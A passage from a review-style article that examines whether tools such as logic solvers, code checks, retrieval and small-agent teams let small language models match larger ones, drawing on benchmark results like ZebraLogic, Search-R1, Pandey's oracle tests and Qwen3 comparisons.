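| Logic-LM, GPT-4 | Law school admission questions | 35.1% | 43.0% |
| Logic-LM, GPT-4 | Simple chains of rules (PrOntoQA) | 98.8% | 83.2% |
| SatLM, code-davinci-002 | Systems of equations | 46.5% | 69.4% |
| SatLM, code-davinci-002 | Law school admission questions | 23.5% | 35.0% |
| LINC, StarCoder+ | FOLIO | 41.8% | 56.0% |
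| LINC, GPT-4 | FOLIO | 75.3% | 72.5% |

The gains were large where a problem required keeping track of many possibilities, and absent or negative where GPT-4 could already follow the argument. An experiment in SatLM helps show where the gain came from. Ye and colleagues had the model write the same formulas but solve them itself, in words. On the systems of equations, this scored 54.5%, which was better than ordinary step-by-step reasoning but well below the 69.4% achieved with the solver. In 40 problems that only the solver got right, nearly three quarters of the model's errors were in planning the solution and the rest were numerical.

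LINC, an early test of the effect of model size, compared StarCoder+, which has 15.5 billion parameters, with GPT-4, which is probably much larger, though OpenAI has not published its size. On ProofWriter, a set of artificial problems in short sentences, StarCoder+ with the prover beat GPT-4 reasoning in words without it by 10 points. This supports claim (b), that a small model with tools can equal a larger one without. But GPT-4 with the prover reached 98.3%, about 16 points ahead of StarCoder+ with the prover. On FOLIO, the prover halved the gap between the two models, from 33.5 points to 16.5. This supports claim (c), that tools shrink the size gap, though the gap shrank partly because GPT-4 gained nothing from the prover.

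### ZebraLogic and the limits of size

To test whether larger models could do this kind of deduction without a solver, Lin and colleagues generated 1,000 puzzles like the one above, in 25 sizes from two houses with two attributes to six houses with six. With N houses and M attributes, the number of possible arrangements is (N!)^M, which grows from 4 for the smallest puzzles to about 10¹⁷ for the largest. A model gets credit only if every entry in the grid is right.

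| Model | All | Under 10³ | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | Over 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 12.8% | 39.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 24.9% | 67.8% | 10.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 32.6% | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7% | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% |
| OpenAI o1 | 81.0% | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% |

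Within the Llama family, size helps a lot on small puzzles and hardly at all on large ones, which Lin and colleagues call the "curse of complexity". DeepSeek-R1 and o1, which were trained to write out long reasoning before answering, also become less accurate as puzzles grow, but the drop comes at larger sizes. An earlier version of o1 produced about 5,300 hidden tokens per puzzle, compared with about 540 for GPT-4o. More recent models do better, and in June 2026 OpenAI's o3-mini led the test's official leaderboard with 91.7%. For this kind of deduction, the amount of written reasoning seems to matter much more than the number of parameters.

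A solver searches the possible arrangements, so the model only has to translate the clues. The number of arrangements grows very quickly with the size of the grid, but the number of clues grows slowly and averages about ten. Solving is rarely the obstacle at these sizes. In *Intermediate Languages Matter* (2025), a comparison of formal languages on other logic tests, solving never took more than a minute.

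### Small models with a solver

He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, gave models one worked example of translating a problem into Python. CodeLlama, with 13 billion parameters, then solved 35.2% of the ZebraLogic puzzles, while GPT-4o solved 28.2% by reasoning in words. This satisfies claim (b) and could be cited as a small model beating a large one, but GPT-4o with the same solver scored 71.7%, a gain of 43.5 points. CodeLlama gained at most 35.2 points, its entire score, so the solver must have widened the gap between the two models.

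Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, found the same pattern with newer models. Their system has the model call a function for each clue, and the solver's feedback goes back to the model for repair. Here are two sizes of Qwen3:

| Qwen3 model | In words | With solver and feedback | Largest ZebraLogic puzzles, with solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 52.7% | 84.9% | 51.5% |
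| 30 billion parameters | 54.2% | 95.6% | 88.0% |

Both models scored zero on the largest puzzles without the solver, and even the smaller one gained a great deal with it. But the gap between the larger and smaller models' scores grew from 1.5 points to 10.7. When two models both fail at the search, their scores are similar, so giving the search to a solver exposes the difference in how well they translate the puzzles into its input.

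The scores for reasoning in words are probably too low, because Skaisgiris and colleagues limited those answers to 4,096 tokens, fewer than the early o1 model used on an average puzzle. So part of the tool gain in this table comes from the model running out of tokens when it reasoned in words. The limit matters less for comparing the two model sizes when both use the solver, and there the smaller model is clearly behind.

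The Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters did better without the solver than with it, though they solved fewer than half the puzzles either way. Special training can lower the model size at which a solver helps. *The Bicameral Model* (2026) describes a system built on the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 in which a second, linked model writes formulas for a solver. The system solved 82.8% of the small ZebraLogic puzzles and 36.7% of the largest. But when the training data left out clues in ZebraLogic's style, its overall score on ZebraLogic dropped to 10.3%, even though it solved 81.1% of puzzles like those in its training. That version had apparently learned to translate particular phrasings more than to translate in general.

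### T1 and its 64 attempts

Tools can also check an answer after the model has written it. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) observed that a 1-billion-parameter Llama model gets steadily worse at checking sums as the number of terms grows, and that running code largely fixes this. In their method, the small model writes 64 solutions to each problem, then writes code to check the calculations in each one and discards those that fail. A copy of the small model with extra training scores the remaining solutions, and the final answer is the one whose solutions have the highest total score.

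On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems, the 1-billion-parameter model with this method beat Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which had no tools and gave one answer per problem. If the solutions are about equally long, writing 64 of them with the small model takes roughly eight times as much computation as writing one with the large model, not counting the checking. The small model still needs less memory, which matters on a phone or laptop, but the result does not show that it reasons as well as the large model in a single attempt.

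The tool didn't account for the whole gain either. Without code, the trained checker also brought the small model up to the larger one's score, but only when it could choose from all 64 solutions. Sampling more answers helps large models too, if something can pick out the right one. Lin and colleagues drew 128 answers per puzzle from GPT-4o, which solves 31.7% of ZebraLogic with one answer. At least one of the 128 was right for 69.1% of the puzzles, but a majority vote got only 37.6%. T1 didn't give the 8-billion-parameter model the same 64 attempts and code checks, so it supports claim (b) but leaves (c) untested.

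Another experiment gives a hint that a code check can substitute for model size. Kang and colleagues kept the code-checking model at 1 billion parameters and varied the size of the model that scored the solutions. The check added 5.2 points on MATH with a 1-billion-parameter scorer and 4.0 with an 8-billion one, so the larger scorer benefited slightly less. The check lowered scores in geometry and on the hardest problems. The code-checking model was also distilled from GPT-4o-mini and a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, so some of its skill came from larger models.

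### How translation varies with size

In these experiments, the solver searched through cases and did the arithmetic, while the model still had to read the problem, choose how to represent it and supply any assumptions the text left out. Most errors occurred in the model's steps. The best model in Skaisgiris and colleagues' tests, the 24-billion-parameter Devstral Small 2, solved 97.9% of ZebraLogic puzzles. Of its 21 failures, 18 occurred in translating puzzles for the solver, two of them over clues that a person might also have found ambiguous. The other three occurred when the software converted correct solutions into the required format.

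Smaller models generally translate worse. In LINC, 38% of StarCoder+'s formulas contained syntax errors, compared with 24% for GPT-3.5 and 13% for GPT-4. In *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model chose the right type of solver 97.7% of the time, almost exactly as often as GPT-4o. But it often wrote formulas that the solver couldn't run, because it hadn't learned the syntax of rarely used formal languages.

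Translation quality depends only loosely on model size, though. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) compares eleven models with 8.2 to 117 billion parameters. Size explained about a quarter of the variation in quality, and the correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.113). Eleven models from different families can't settle the matter, but the result suggests that training matters a great deal in this range. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (Thatikonda, Han and colleagues, 2026) reduced small models' errors by training them on examples from large models and splitting the translation into two stages. In *Worst-Case Symbolic Constraints Analysis and Generalisation with Large Language Models* (2025), solver-guided training raised a 3-billion-parameter model from 9.8% to 41.1% on a specialised test, above some models with 10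 and 14 billion parameters but below those with 32 billion.

On this evidence, a general-purpose model seems to need a few billion parameters before a solver helps with such puzzles, though I wouldn't call this a fixed threshold, and specialised training can lower it.

### Why few expert questions come ready to formalise

Logic puzzles suit a solver because the text contains everything needed to solve them. *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (2026) predicts that a small model with a solver will do best on tasks with explicit constraints, little ambiguity and many cases to search. Expert exam questions rarely fit that description because their writers rely on background knowledge they share with readers.

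A prover can fail because an obvious fact was left unstated. In an example from LINC, one premise is that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and another is that Harry read *Walden*. The prover could not conclude that Harry gained knowledge, because the model had never stated that Harry is a person. Science questions leave much more background unstated. He and Wang had GPT-4o answer questions from EntailmentBank, which require combining science facts into an argument. It scored 81.8% when reasoning in words and 27.4% when it had to write the problem in Prolog, a logic programming language. They attribute the drop mainly to rules implicit in the wording and to complicated sentences, though they also gave the model no worked example in Prolog, which probably lowered the second score.

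A good model can supply some of the missing assumptions as it translates. In examples from Ye and colleagues, the model correctly took "animals" to mean the chickens and cows in a problem, or used the fact that red is a primary colour. But these assumptions come from the model's own knowledge, so a small model translating expert exam questions would lack facts and methods it needs.

HLE's many mathematics questions look like the best candidates, and a program can help when the answer is a number it can compute or find by trying cases. The question about graphs is harder to handle this way, because testing small examples can suggest an answer but can't prove it for every graph in a class.

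The radium question also contains a calculation, and a small model could easily write the program for it. But the model has to supply the number of helium atoms produced per decayed radium atom, and the program runs without an error whether that number is one, four or five.

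## Testing whether a small model can use what it retrieves

When a small search agent gets the radium question wrong, its score doesn't show whether the search missed the table of isotopes or the model failed to use it. Better search can fix the first problem, but the second may require more training or more parameters.

### The oracle test

To tell these failures apart, researchers skip the search and put passages that contain the needed information, called oracle evidence, directly in the model's input. Any remaining wrong answers come from reading or reasoning.

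How informative the test is depends largely on which passages the experimenter picks. The strictest choice is a passage that a person has confirmed supports the answer. An easier one is any passage that contains the words of the answer, which software can find. But a page can mention Denmark without stating that the Jutland Peninsula is there, and a model that can't answer from such a page hasn't misread it. For the radium question, the right passage would be the table of isotopes, which doesn't state the answer, so the test would measure inference as well as reading.

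If the test supplies a single passage, the model only has to extract the answer. Adding irrelevant passages tests whether it can also pick out the useful one, as a search agent must. A question that links two facts needs a passage for each.

The experimenter should also ask every question without passages first, to separate those the model can already answer from those it can't. Retrieval can raise the score only on questions the model got wrong and lower it only on questions it got right, so a total score mixes two opposite effects. This split is slightly unreliable, because a model that guessed right once may guess wrong the next time, with or without passages. Asking every question twice without passages would show how many answers change by chance.

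| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Oracle passages help far more than ordinary search | Search is the weak point, and better queries or a better engine would help |
| The score stays low even with oracle passages | The model reads or reasons poorly, and better search won't fix that |
| The model loses answers it gave correctly without passages | The extra text distracts the model or overrides what it knew |
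| A larger model gains more from the same passages | Using evidence depends on size, contrary to claim (c) |

### Pandey's five models

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) reports this test on SmolLM2, three sizes of Qwen2.5, and Llama 3.1, which range from 360 million to 8 billion parameters. Half of the 1,000 questions came from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA, whose questions each link two facts from Wikipedia.

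Pandey compared four conditions: no retrieval, a keyword search, a "dense" search that matches texts by meaning, and oracle passages. The passages came from one collection of 500,000, about 2% of English Wikipedia. For the oracle condition, Pandey looked for a passage in this collection that contained the reference answer and put it at the top of the results. Such a passage existed for 756 questions, and the main results cover only those. An answer counted as correct only if it matched a reference answer, apart from capitals, punctuation and articles such as "the".

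Without retrieval, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 18.5% of the questions correctly, the 3-billion model 13.6% and the 1.5-billion model 9.0%. These count as each model's known questions, so without retrieval every model scores 100% on its known questions and 0% on its unknown ones by definition. The smallest model answered only 11 questions correctly without retrieval and none with any kind of retrieval, so the table leaves it out.

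| Questions | Passages | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Dense search | 4.6% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unknown | Oracle | 10.0% | 12.8% | 14.6% |
| Known | Dense search | 36.0% | 46.4% | 48.8% |
| Known | Oracle | 43.0% | 54.4% | 58.4% |

Even with an "oracle" passage, one chosen to contain the answer, the 7-billion-parameter model failed on about 85% of the questions it hadn't known. With retrieval, these three models also got wrong between 42% and 64% of the questions they had answered correctly without it. For the two smaller models, oracle passages did about as much harm as ordinary ones, within the margin of error. Pandey concludes that the harm comes from the presence of extra text, whatever its quality.

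A short formula combines the two effects:

net change = (share unknown × gain on unknown) − (share known × loss on known)

For the 7-billion-parameter model with dense search, this gives 0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = 6.5 − 9.5, or about −3 points. This net change is the tool gain G(p), written as the difference between two parts. Because it is negative, even claim (a), that tools raise a small model's score, fails here.

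With oracle passages, the same formula gives gains of 4.2 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 4.9 for the 3-billion one and 4.0 for the 1.5-billion one. Adding these to the closed-book scores gives 22.7%, 18.5% and 13.0%. The 3-billion-parameter model with oracle passages therefore matches the 7-billion one without them, as claim (b) predicts. But the gap between the 1.5-billion and 7-billion models barely changes, from 9.5 points to 9.7. The oracle passages helped all three sizes about equally, so they replaced none of the advantage of size.

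Pandey used software to sort 2,588 wrong answers that models gave when supplied with oracle passages, and checked a sample by hand. In 61% of the 7-billion-parameter model's failures, the answer had no meaningful overlap with the passage. In another 24%, the model declined to answer. Telling a model that it could ignore the passages didn't help much. With dense search, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 12.5% when told this, 12.0% when not told, and 19.5% when given no passages.

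### Better passages give a different result

The oracle passages were probably much weaker than the name suggests. Pandey chose the 2% of Wikipedia by a fixed rule applied to article titles, which works like a random draw, so an article that answers a given question had about a one in fifty chance of being included. Several articles may answer the same question, but that hardly explains how three quarters of the questions had a matching passage. Many of these passages must have contained the answer's words in an unrelated context.

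Pandey acknowledges that some of the passages were poor, and found that dropping the worst-scoring 15% changed little. But the share of poor passages could easily be higher than 15%. One listed failure is a model's reply that it couldn't determine from the context who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*. If the passage only mentioned Andrew Lloyd Webber in passing, that reply was correct, since the standard prompt told the model to answer from the context.

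Exact matching also rejected some good answers. One model wrote that the Eiffel Tower was built between 1887 and 1889, and was marked wrong because the reference answer was "1889". Accepting wordy or partly matching answers would raise the 7-billion-parameter model's score on unknown questions from 14.6% to about 21%.

The small collection also made ordinary search worse. Dense search put a passage with the answer among its top five results for only 28.2% of Natural Questions items and 20.8% of HotpotQA items, so the test mostly measured how a model responds to irrelevant text.

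*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gave two of the same Qwen2.5 models, without any special training, three passages per question from a complete copy of Wikipedia. It also scored answers by exact match.

| Test | Retrieval | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | Size gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | None | 10.6% | 13.4% | 2.8 |
| Natural Questions | Three passages | 34.8% | 34.9% | 0.1 |
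| HotpotQA | None | 14.9% | 18.3% | 3.4 |
| HotpotQA | Three passages | 25.5% | 29.9% | 4.4 |

So the harm Pandey measured does not occur in all models this small. On Natural Questions, where one passage usually holds the answer, retrieval eliminated the gap between the two model sizes. On HotpotQA, where the model has to connect two facts, retrieval helped both models but widened the gap by a point. These differences are modest and come from only two sizes, but they fit the idea that retrieval replaces stored facts better than inference.

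Pandey also compressed the Qwen and SmolLM2 weights to 4 bits, which can weaken a model. Compression is probably not the main cause of the losses, because the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with 16-bit weights, also did worse with retrieval, falling from 24.0% to 17.5% or lower. That model answered only 200 questions and never received oracle passages, so its results don't show how well uncompressed models use good evidence.

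*Search, Do not Guess* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger oracle test. It used 926 questions that link several facts and that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 had answered correctly using search. Given the evidence from those runs, the 1.7-billion-parameter version answered 74.7% correctly. The paper compares this with 47.9%, but that is also the score of a distilled version of the small model on a different sample of questions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Still, 74.7% is far above 14.6%, and the model is about a quarter of the size of Pandey's.

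This evidence was unusually easy to use. The larger model had worked out which facts to look up and condensed the documents for each search into one to three sentences. For a question about which country the director of the film *The Great Silence* was born in, the evidence would be that Sergio Corbucci directed it and was born in Italy. Liu and colleagues conclude that the small model's main weakness is finding information, not reasoning. They are probably right for questions like this one. But they selected questions that the larger model could answer, and the small one still got a quarter of them wrong with the same evidence.

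### Training small models to search

None of Pandey's models had special training in using retrieved text. Reinforcement learning can provide this training. The model tries a task many times, and training makes the steps of successful attempts more likely. Jin and colleagues let the model search up to a set number of times and rewarded it only when its final answer exactly matched the reference. They also excluded the retrieved text from the training objective, much as Zhao and colleagues excluded looked-up values. Without this exclusion, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score dropped from 43.1% to 34.3%.

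Training used Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and the table gives average scores on seven sets of factual questions. The trained models started from Qwen's base versions, which have had no training in following instructions, while the untrained models are Qwen's instruction-tuned versions.

| Condition | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | Size gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no retrieval | 13.4% | 18.1% | 4.7 |
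| Untrained, three passages | 27.0% | 30.4% | 3.4 |
| Trained without search | 22.9% | 27.6% | 4.7 |
| Trained with search | 30.3% | 43.1% | 12.8 |

Training without any search raised both scores by about 9.5 points, so part of Search-R1's improvement does not come from retrieval. The fairest measure of what search adds is the difference between the last two rows, which is 7.4 points for the smaller model and 15.5 for the larger. When training started from the instruction-following versions, the differences were 10.1 and 11.4 points. Search training helped both models, but it helped the larger one more, which is the opposite of claim (c).

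*Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later trained the 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 model further, rewarding a correct answer only if the least probable token in the model's search queries was above a set probability. The average score on the same seven tests rose to 34.4%, compared with 30.9% after further training with the ordinary reward. This was still well below the 43.1% scored by the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1.

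The reward may explain part of this gap. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters. Their method compares five attempts at each question and learns from the differences in reward, so the model learns almost nothing when all five score zero. A very small model is wrong most of the time. After equal training, average scores were about 31% with partial credit for answers that share words with the reference, and 27% with the exact-match reward that Search-R1 used. The 7-billion-parameter model in Search-R1 may therefore have received more useful feedback than the 3-billion one, though Jayadas and colleagues tested only one model size.

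Jayadas and colleagues' best run raised the model's score from 9.2% to 35.2%, with no larger model supplying examples during training. Much of this gain probably came from the model learning to finish its answers. At the start of training, more than 70% of its attempts gave no valid answer, usually because they reached the length limit. By the end, that share was about 1%. The trained model scored about the same as an older Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, which reached 34.1% after search training. Jayadas and colleagues warn against treating this as a finding about size, because the two models belong to different generations and had different training data and rewards.

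Liu and colleagues used distillation instead of reinforcement learning. They had noticed that small models search less than large ones, despite storing less knowledge. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model made 1.72 searches per question, compared with 3.02 for the 32-billion-parameter model. When asked about *The Great Silence*, the small model wrongly stated that Sergio Leone had directed the film, without searching to check. They then trained it only on runs in which the larger model had looked up every fact, even those it could probably have recalled without searching.

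| Model and training | HotpotQA | Frames | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, untrained | 42.3 | 15.2 | 3.2 |
| 1.7 billion, trained to always search | 57.6 | 25.2 | 10.0 |
| 8 billion, untrained | 58.2 | 30.2 | 16.0 |
| 32 billion, untrained | 60.3 | 36.6 | 21.0 |

These scores give partial credit for overlapping words. On HotpotQA, the source of the training questions, the small model nearly matched one nineteen times its size. On Frames and BrowseComp-Plus, which require longer searches, it scored more than 10 points lower than the larger model. A 32-billion-parameter model also summarised the search results for every agent in the table, so none of the small models processed its search results without help.

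Pandey suggests that small models should search only when they are unlikely to know the answer. But small models judge their own knowledge badly, which is why *Evolve* supplies text every time. Liu and colleagues let models answer from memory on the 5% of queries the models were most confident about. The trained small model lost 4.8 points, while the 32-billion-parameter model lost 0.3. Wu and colleagues found a similar problem in their 3-billion-parameter model. Even after the new training, 34.7% of the steps it took without searching contained errors, while only 19.9% of its searches were for things it already knew. Until small models get better at judging what they know, searching every time seems safer, provided the search engine is good.

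Developers can also change the harness. *How Harnesses Reshape Agentic Search* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents H-Search, which keeps a record of the evidence found so far and shows the model an organised summary at each step instead of its whole search history. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for this harness found 83.9% of the reference evidence for HotpotQA questions. GLM-5.2, a model 27.5 times as large, found 67.7% with Search-R1's method. Only the smaller model had the new harness, so the comparison supports claim (b) at most. Unlike an oracle test, it measures how much evidence the agents found, not how well they answered.

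### Two tests in expert fields

Most of these questions ask for a name, date or place that is stated in Wikipedia. Expert questions require more of the model reading the retrieved text. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (Kelber, Jobst and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on two kinds of question about research papers.

In PubMedQA, the model answers yes, no or maybe to a biomedical question. In a kind of oracle test, where the models were given the relevant passages from the paper's abstract, the smaller model scored 62.4% and the larger 75.6%. With no passages, they scored 64.4% and 64.8%. The test set-ups differ, so the scores can be compared between model sizes but not between conditions. In this case, the larger model had a clear advantage, about 13 points, only when both models had the right text.

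The other test has 108 questions that require combining several papers. A model acting as judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 for organisation, coverage and relevance. Retrieval lowered the smaller model's average from 4.19 to 3.72 and the larger one's from 4.32 to 4.04, again widening the gap between them. These scores don't measure whether an answer is true, and a model without retrieval can't cite its sources, which matters a lot to scientists. Extra training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score with retrieval to 4.00, almost matching the larger model, which didn't get that training. Kelber and colleagues conclude that retrieval and size are "complementary rather than interchangeable".

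The best evidence in the other direction comes from fusion physics. For *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026), Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory and NVIDIA wrote 250 questions about inertial confinement fusion, in which lasers or other drivers compress a fuel capsule until it ignites. The questions include calculations, derivations and explanations, and all but one require the model to write its own answer. Three models graded each answer without being told which model had written it. An answer with a serious physics error could earn at most 40% of the marks, even if its final number was right.

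One study tested Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 without outside help and with evidence from URSA and Open Deep Research, two research agents that search the literature.

| Evidence | Gemma 4 | GPT-5.4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 63.2 | 28.5 |
| From URSA | 48.5 | 63.9 | 15.4 |
| From Open Deep Research | 49.4 | 64.5 | 15.1 |

Retrieval closed nearly half the gap, which supports claim (c). But even with the better of the two sets of evidence, Gemma 4 scored about 14 points below GPT-5.4 with no retrieved evidence, so claim (b) fails. GPT-5.4's gains from retrieval were too small to be statistically significant, even though it was far from full marks. Most of its remaining errors were probably ones that the retrieved literature couldn't fix.

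The comparison has some weaknesses. GPT-5.4 was one of the three graders, and although the graders didn't know whose answers they were marking, a model may rate reasoning like its own more highly. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5.4's size, so the gap in parameters is unknown. The study also compares only one smaller and one larger model, in a single field.

Radha and colleagues also tried storing the knowledge in the weights. They trained a 49-billion-parameter model on 17 billion tokens of scientific papers and about a million worked questions, which raised its score by 10.7 points. Gemma 4 gained about 14 points from retrieval without further training. The starting models differ, but the results suggest that looking up specialist knowledge can be at least as effective as training on it, and much cheaper.

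Gemma 4 improved mainly because it made fewer serious physics errors, such as wrong equations and wrong units. A retrieved paper can supply the right equation, so much of this gain could come from better facts and methods rather than better reasoning.

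## Comparing small and large models with and without tools

The fusion study tested a smaller and a larger model, each with and without retrieval, which provides the four scores needed to test claim (c). But the models came from different companies, so they differed in training as well as size. Comparing two sizes of model from the same family would better isolate the effect of size.

### Four scores, and what a missing one hides

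The experiment tests at least two models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way on the same data, each with and without tools. The questions, search engine, harness, grading and output limit stay the same. Claim (c) holds if the small model gains more from tools than the large model does.

Few reports give all four scores. The Chinese company DeepSeek does for its V4 series, which has two sizes: V4-Flash with 284 billion parameters and V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion. Unsloth's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, a copy of the company's own description of its August 2026 release, lists these scores on HLE:

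| Model | Without tools | With tools | Tool gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, July release | 37.8% | 51.5% | 13.7 |
| V4-Pro, August release | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 |
| Size gap | 4.9 | 8.5 | |

The larger model gained more from tools, so the gap grew. A report that left out one or two of these scores could easily give a different impression:

| Missing score | What the reader would see | What the reader would miss |
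|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro with tools | The small model beats the large one, 51.5% to 42.7% | With tools, the large model leads by 8.5 points |
| V4-Pro without tools | The large model leads by 8.5 points | Its lead was only 4.9 points before tools |
| V4-Flash without tools | The small model reaches 51.5% | It reaches 37.8% with no tools at all |
| Both scores without tools | The large model leads by 8.5 points | How much either model gained from tools |

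Reports on small search agents often have the gap in the last row, because their developers only test the agents with tools.

The budget for reasoning and searching also affects the comparison. DeepSeek tested earlier preview versions of both models at two levels of reasoning effort on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. At the "high" level, V4-Flash scored 53.5% and V4-Pro 80.4%. At the maximum level, they scored 73.2% and 83.4%. The gap fell from 26.9 points to 10.2 because the smaller model benefited more from extra reasoning and searching. A small agent will therefore look good beside a large model that has a tighter budget.

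A test of which model reasons better should give both the same number of tokens. Someone deciding which model to run may prefer to compare them at equal cost, which gives the cheaper model many more tokens, as with the 64 attempts in T1.

Whether the models were scored on the same questions needs checking. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that other rankings often mix scores on the full exam with scores on the text-only part.

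### Qwen3 at 8 and 32 billion parameters

Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, ran the four-score experiment on two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. They used five tests:

- GAIA: 165 tasks for a general assistant, which often require several searches or an attached file.
- MuSiQue: 200 questions that link facts from several documents.
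- AIME: 60 problems from an American mathematics competition.
- GPQA-Diamond: all 198 questions.
- HLE: 200 questions chosen at random.

In the "direct" condition, the model itself uses web search, a Python interpreter and a file reader. The scores below are for Qwen3 in "thinking" mode, where it writes out its reasoning before it acts. Each pair gives the score without tools, then the score with them.

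| Test | 8 billion parameters | Tool gain | 32 billion | Tool gain | Size gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 8.5 / 21.8 | 13.3 | 11.5 / 23.0 | 11.5 | 3.0 / 1.2 |
| MuSiQue | 6.0 / 13.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 / 15.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 / 2.0 |
| AIME | 36.7 / 40.0 | 3.3 | 45.0 / 45.0 | 0.0 | 8.3 / 5.0 |
| GPQA | 50.0 / 45.5 | −4.5 | 61.1 / 60.1 | −1.0 | 11.1 / 14.6 |
| HLE | 1.5 / 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 / 6.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 / 3.5 |

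On GAIA, which depends heavily on search, tools closed 60% of the score gap between the small and large models. They also narrowed the gap on MuSiQue and AIME, but it widened on the two expert exams. Tools lowered both models' scores on GPQA, and the smaller model's score fell more.

Żywot and colleagues attribute the losses on GPQA to search results overriding what the model already knew. In one of their examples, a search returned a wrong identifier, and the model used it in a calculation that it could have done correctly from memory. In others, the search found nothing and the model said it had too little information, when it might have recalled the answer. Pandey measured the same kind of harm. The 32-billion-parameter model may have lost less because it was better at ignoring bad results.

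Whether claim (b) holds also depends on the test. The 8-billion-parameter model with tools beat the larger model without them on GAIA and MuSiQue. It also led by 0.5 points on HLE, a difference of one question, but was 15.6 points behind on GPQA.

These results fit the idea that retrieval replaces stored facts but helps little with the rest of an expert question. But the changes amount to only a few questions. On GAIA, the larger model's lead fell from five questions to two, and on HLE it rose from two to seven. The same study reports scores with thinking mode off, where the gap moved in the opposite direction on three of the five tests. It widened on GAIA (from 4.3 points to 5.4) and AIME (3.4 to 8.3), and narrowed on GPQA (8.6 to 7.1). Most current agents reason before acting, so the thinking-mode results in the table above are more relevant. Still, if one setting can reverse the result,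 neither direction is well established at these sample sizes.

### A team of small agents

The study's main claim concerns a team of four copies of the 8-billion-parameter model. One copy, the planner, assigns tasks to the other three, which search the web, write code and read files. At each step, the planner receives the question and short notes from a structured memory instead of the full conversation. The notes cover its first analysis of the question, the steps so far and their results. The table compares this team, in which only the planner uses thinking mode, with single models that use the same tools directly.

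| Test | 8 billion, single | 8-billion team | Team without web search | Team without memory | 32 billion, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 21.8 | 23.0 | 13.3 | 21.8 | 23.0 |
| MuSiQue | 13.0 | 14.0 | 4.0 | 18.0 | 15.0 |
| AIME | 40.0 | 55.0 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 45.0 |
| GPQA | 45.5 | 58.6 | 57.1 | 50.5 | 60.1 |
| HLE | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 6.5 |

On HLE, the team answered eight of 200 questions correctly and the larger model answered thirteen. The team matched the larger model on GAIA, beat it by 10 points on AIME, and came within 1.5 points of it on GPQA and MuSiQue.

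Retrieval accounts for the team's results on GAIA and MuSiQue, which fall sharply without web search. It can't account for the results on AIME or GPQA, because with the planner thinking, the team made no tool calls on AIME and only five on GPQA. Removing the memory lowered the team's scores to 36.7% on AIME and 50.5% on GPQA, almost the same as the 8-billion-parameter model scores alone with no tools (36.7% and 50.0%). The planner probably analyses the question first and then answers with that analysis in its input, which amounts to a second round of reasoning.

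An 8-billion-parameter "agent team" scored 58.6% on GPQA but hardly searched, so its score is little evidence that search can make up for model size. The 32-billion-parameter model was not given the same memory on GPQA or AIME, so the score needed to test claim (c) is missing.

Żywot and colleagues built teams with larger models for GAIA. With thinking turned on for every model, a 32-billion-parameter planner scored between 21.2% and 23.6%, depending on the size of its helpers, while an 8-billion-parameter planner scored 24.8%. They describe the benefit of a larger planner as moderate when thinking is on only for the planner. Model size in this range may matter little on GAIA once the search works.

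The evidence for the small team is stronger on speed. It averaged 8.5 seconds per question, against 34.3 seconds for the single 32-billion-parameter model with tools on the same hardware.

*Rethinking Scale* (Wang, 2026), presented at the ACL conference on computational linguistics, compares models with fewer than 10 billion parameters working alone, as single agents with tools, and in teams that route each question to a specialist. Step-by-step reasoning with tools improved results substantially, which supports claim (a). Single agents gave the best balance of performance and cost, while teams added overhead for limited gains. The study covers only small models, so its results can't be used to test claims (b) or (c).

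### Which part of a search team needs size

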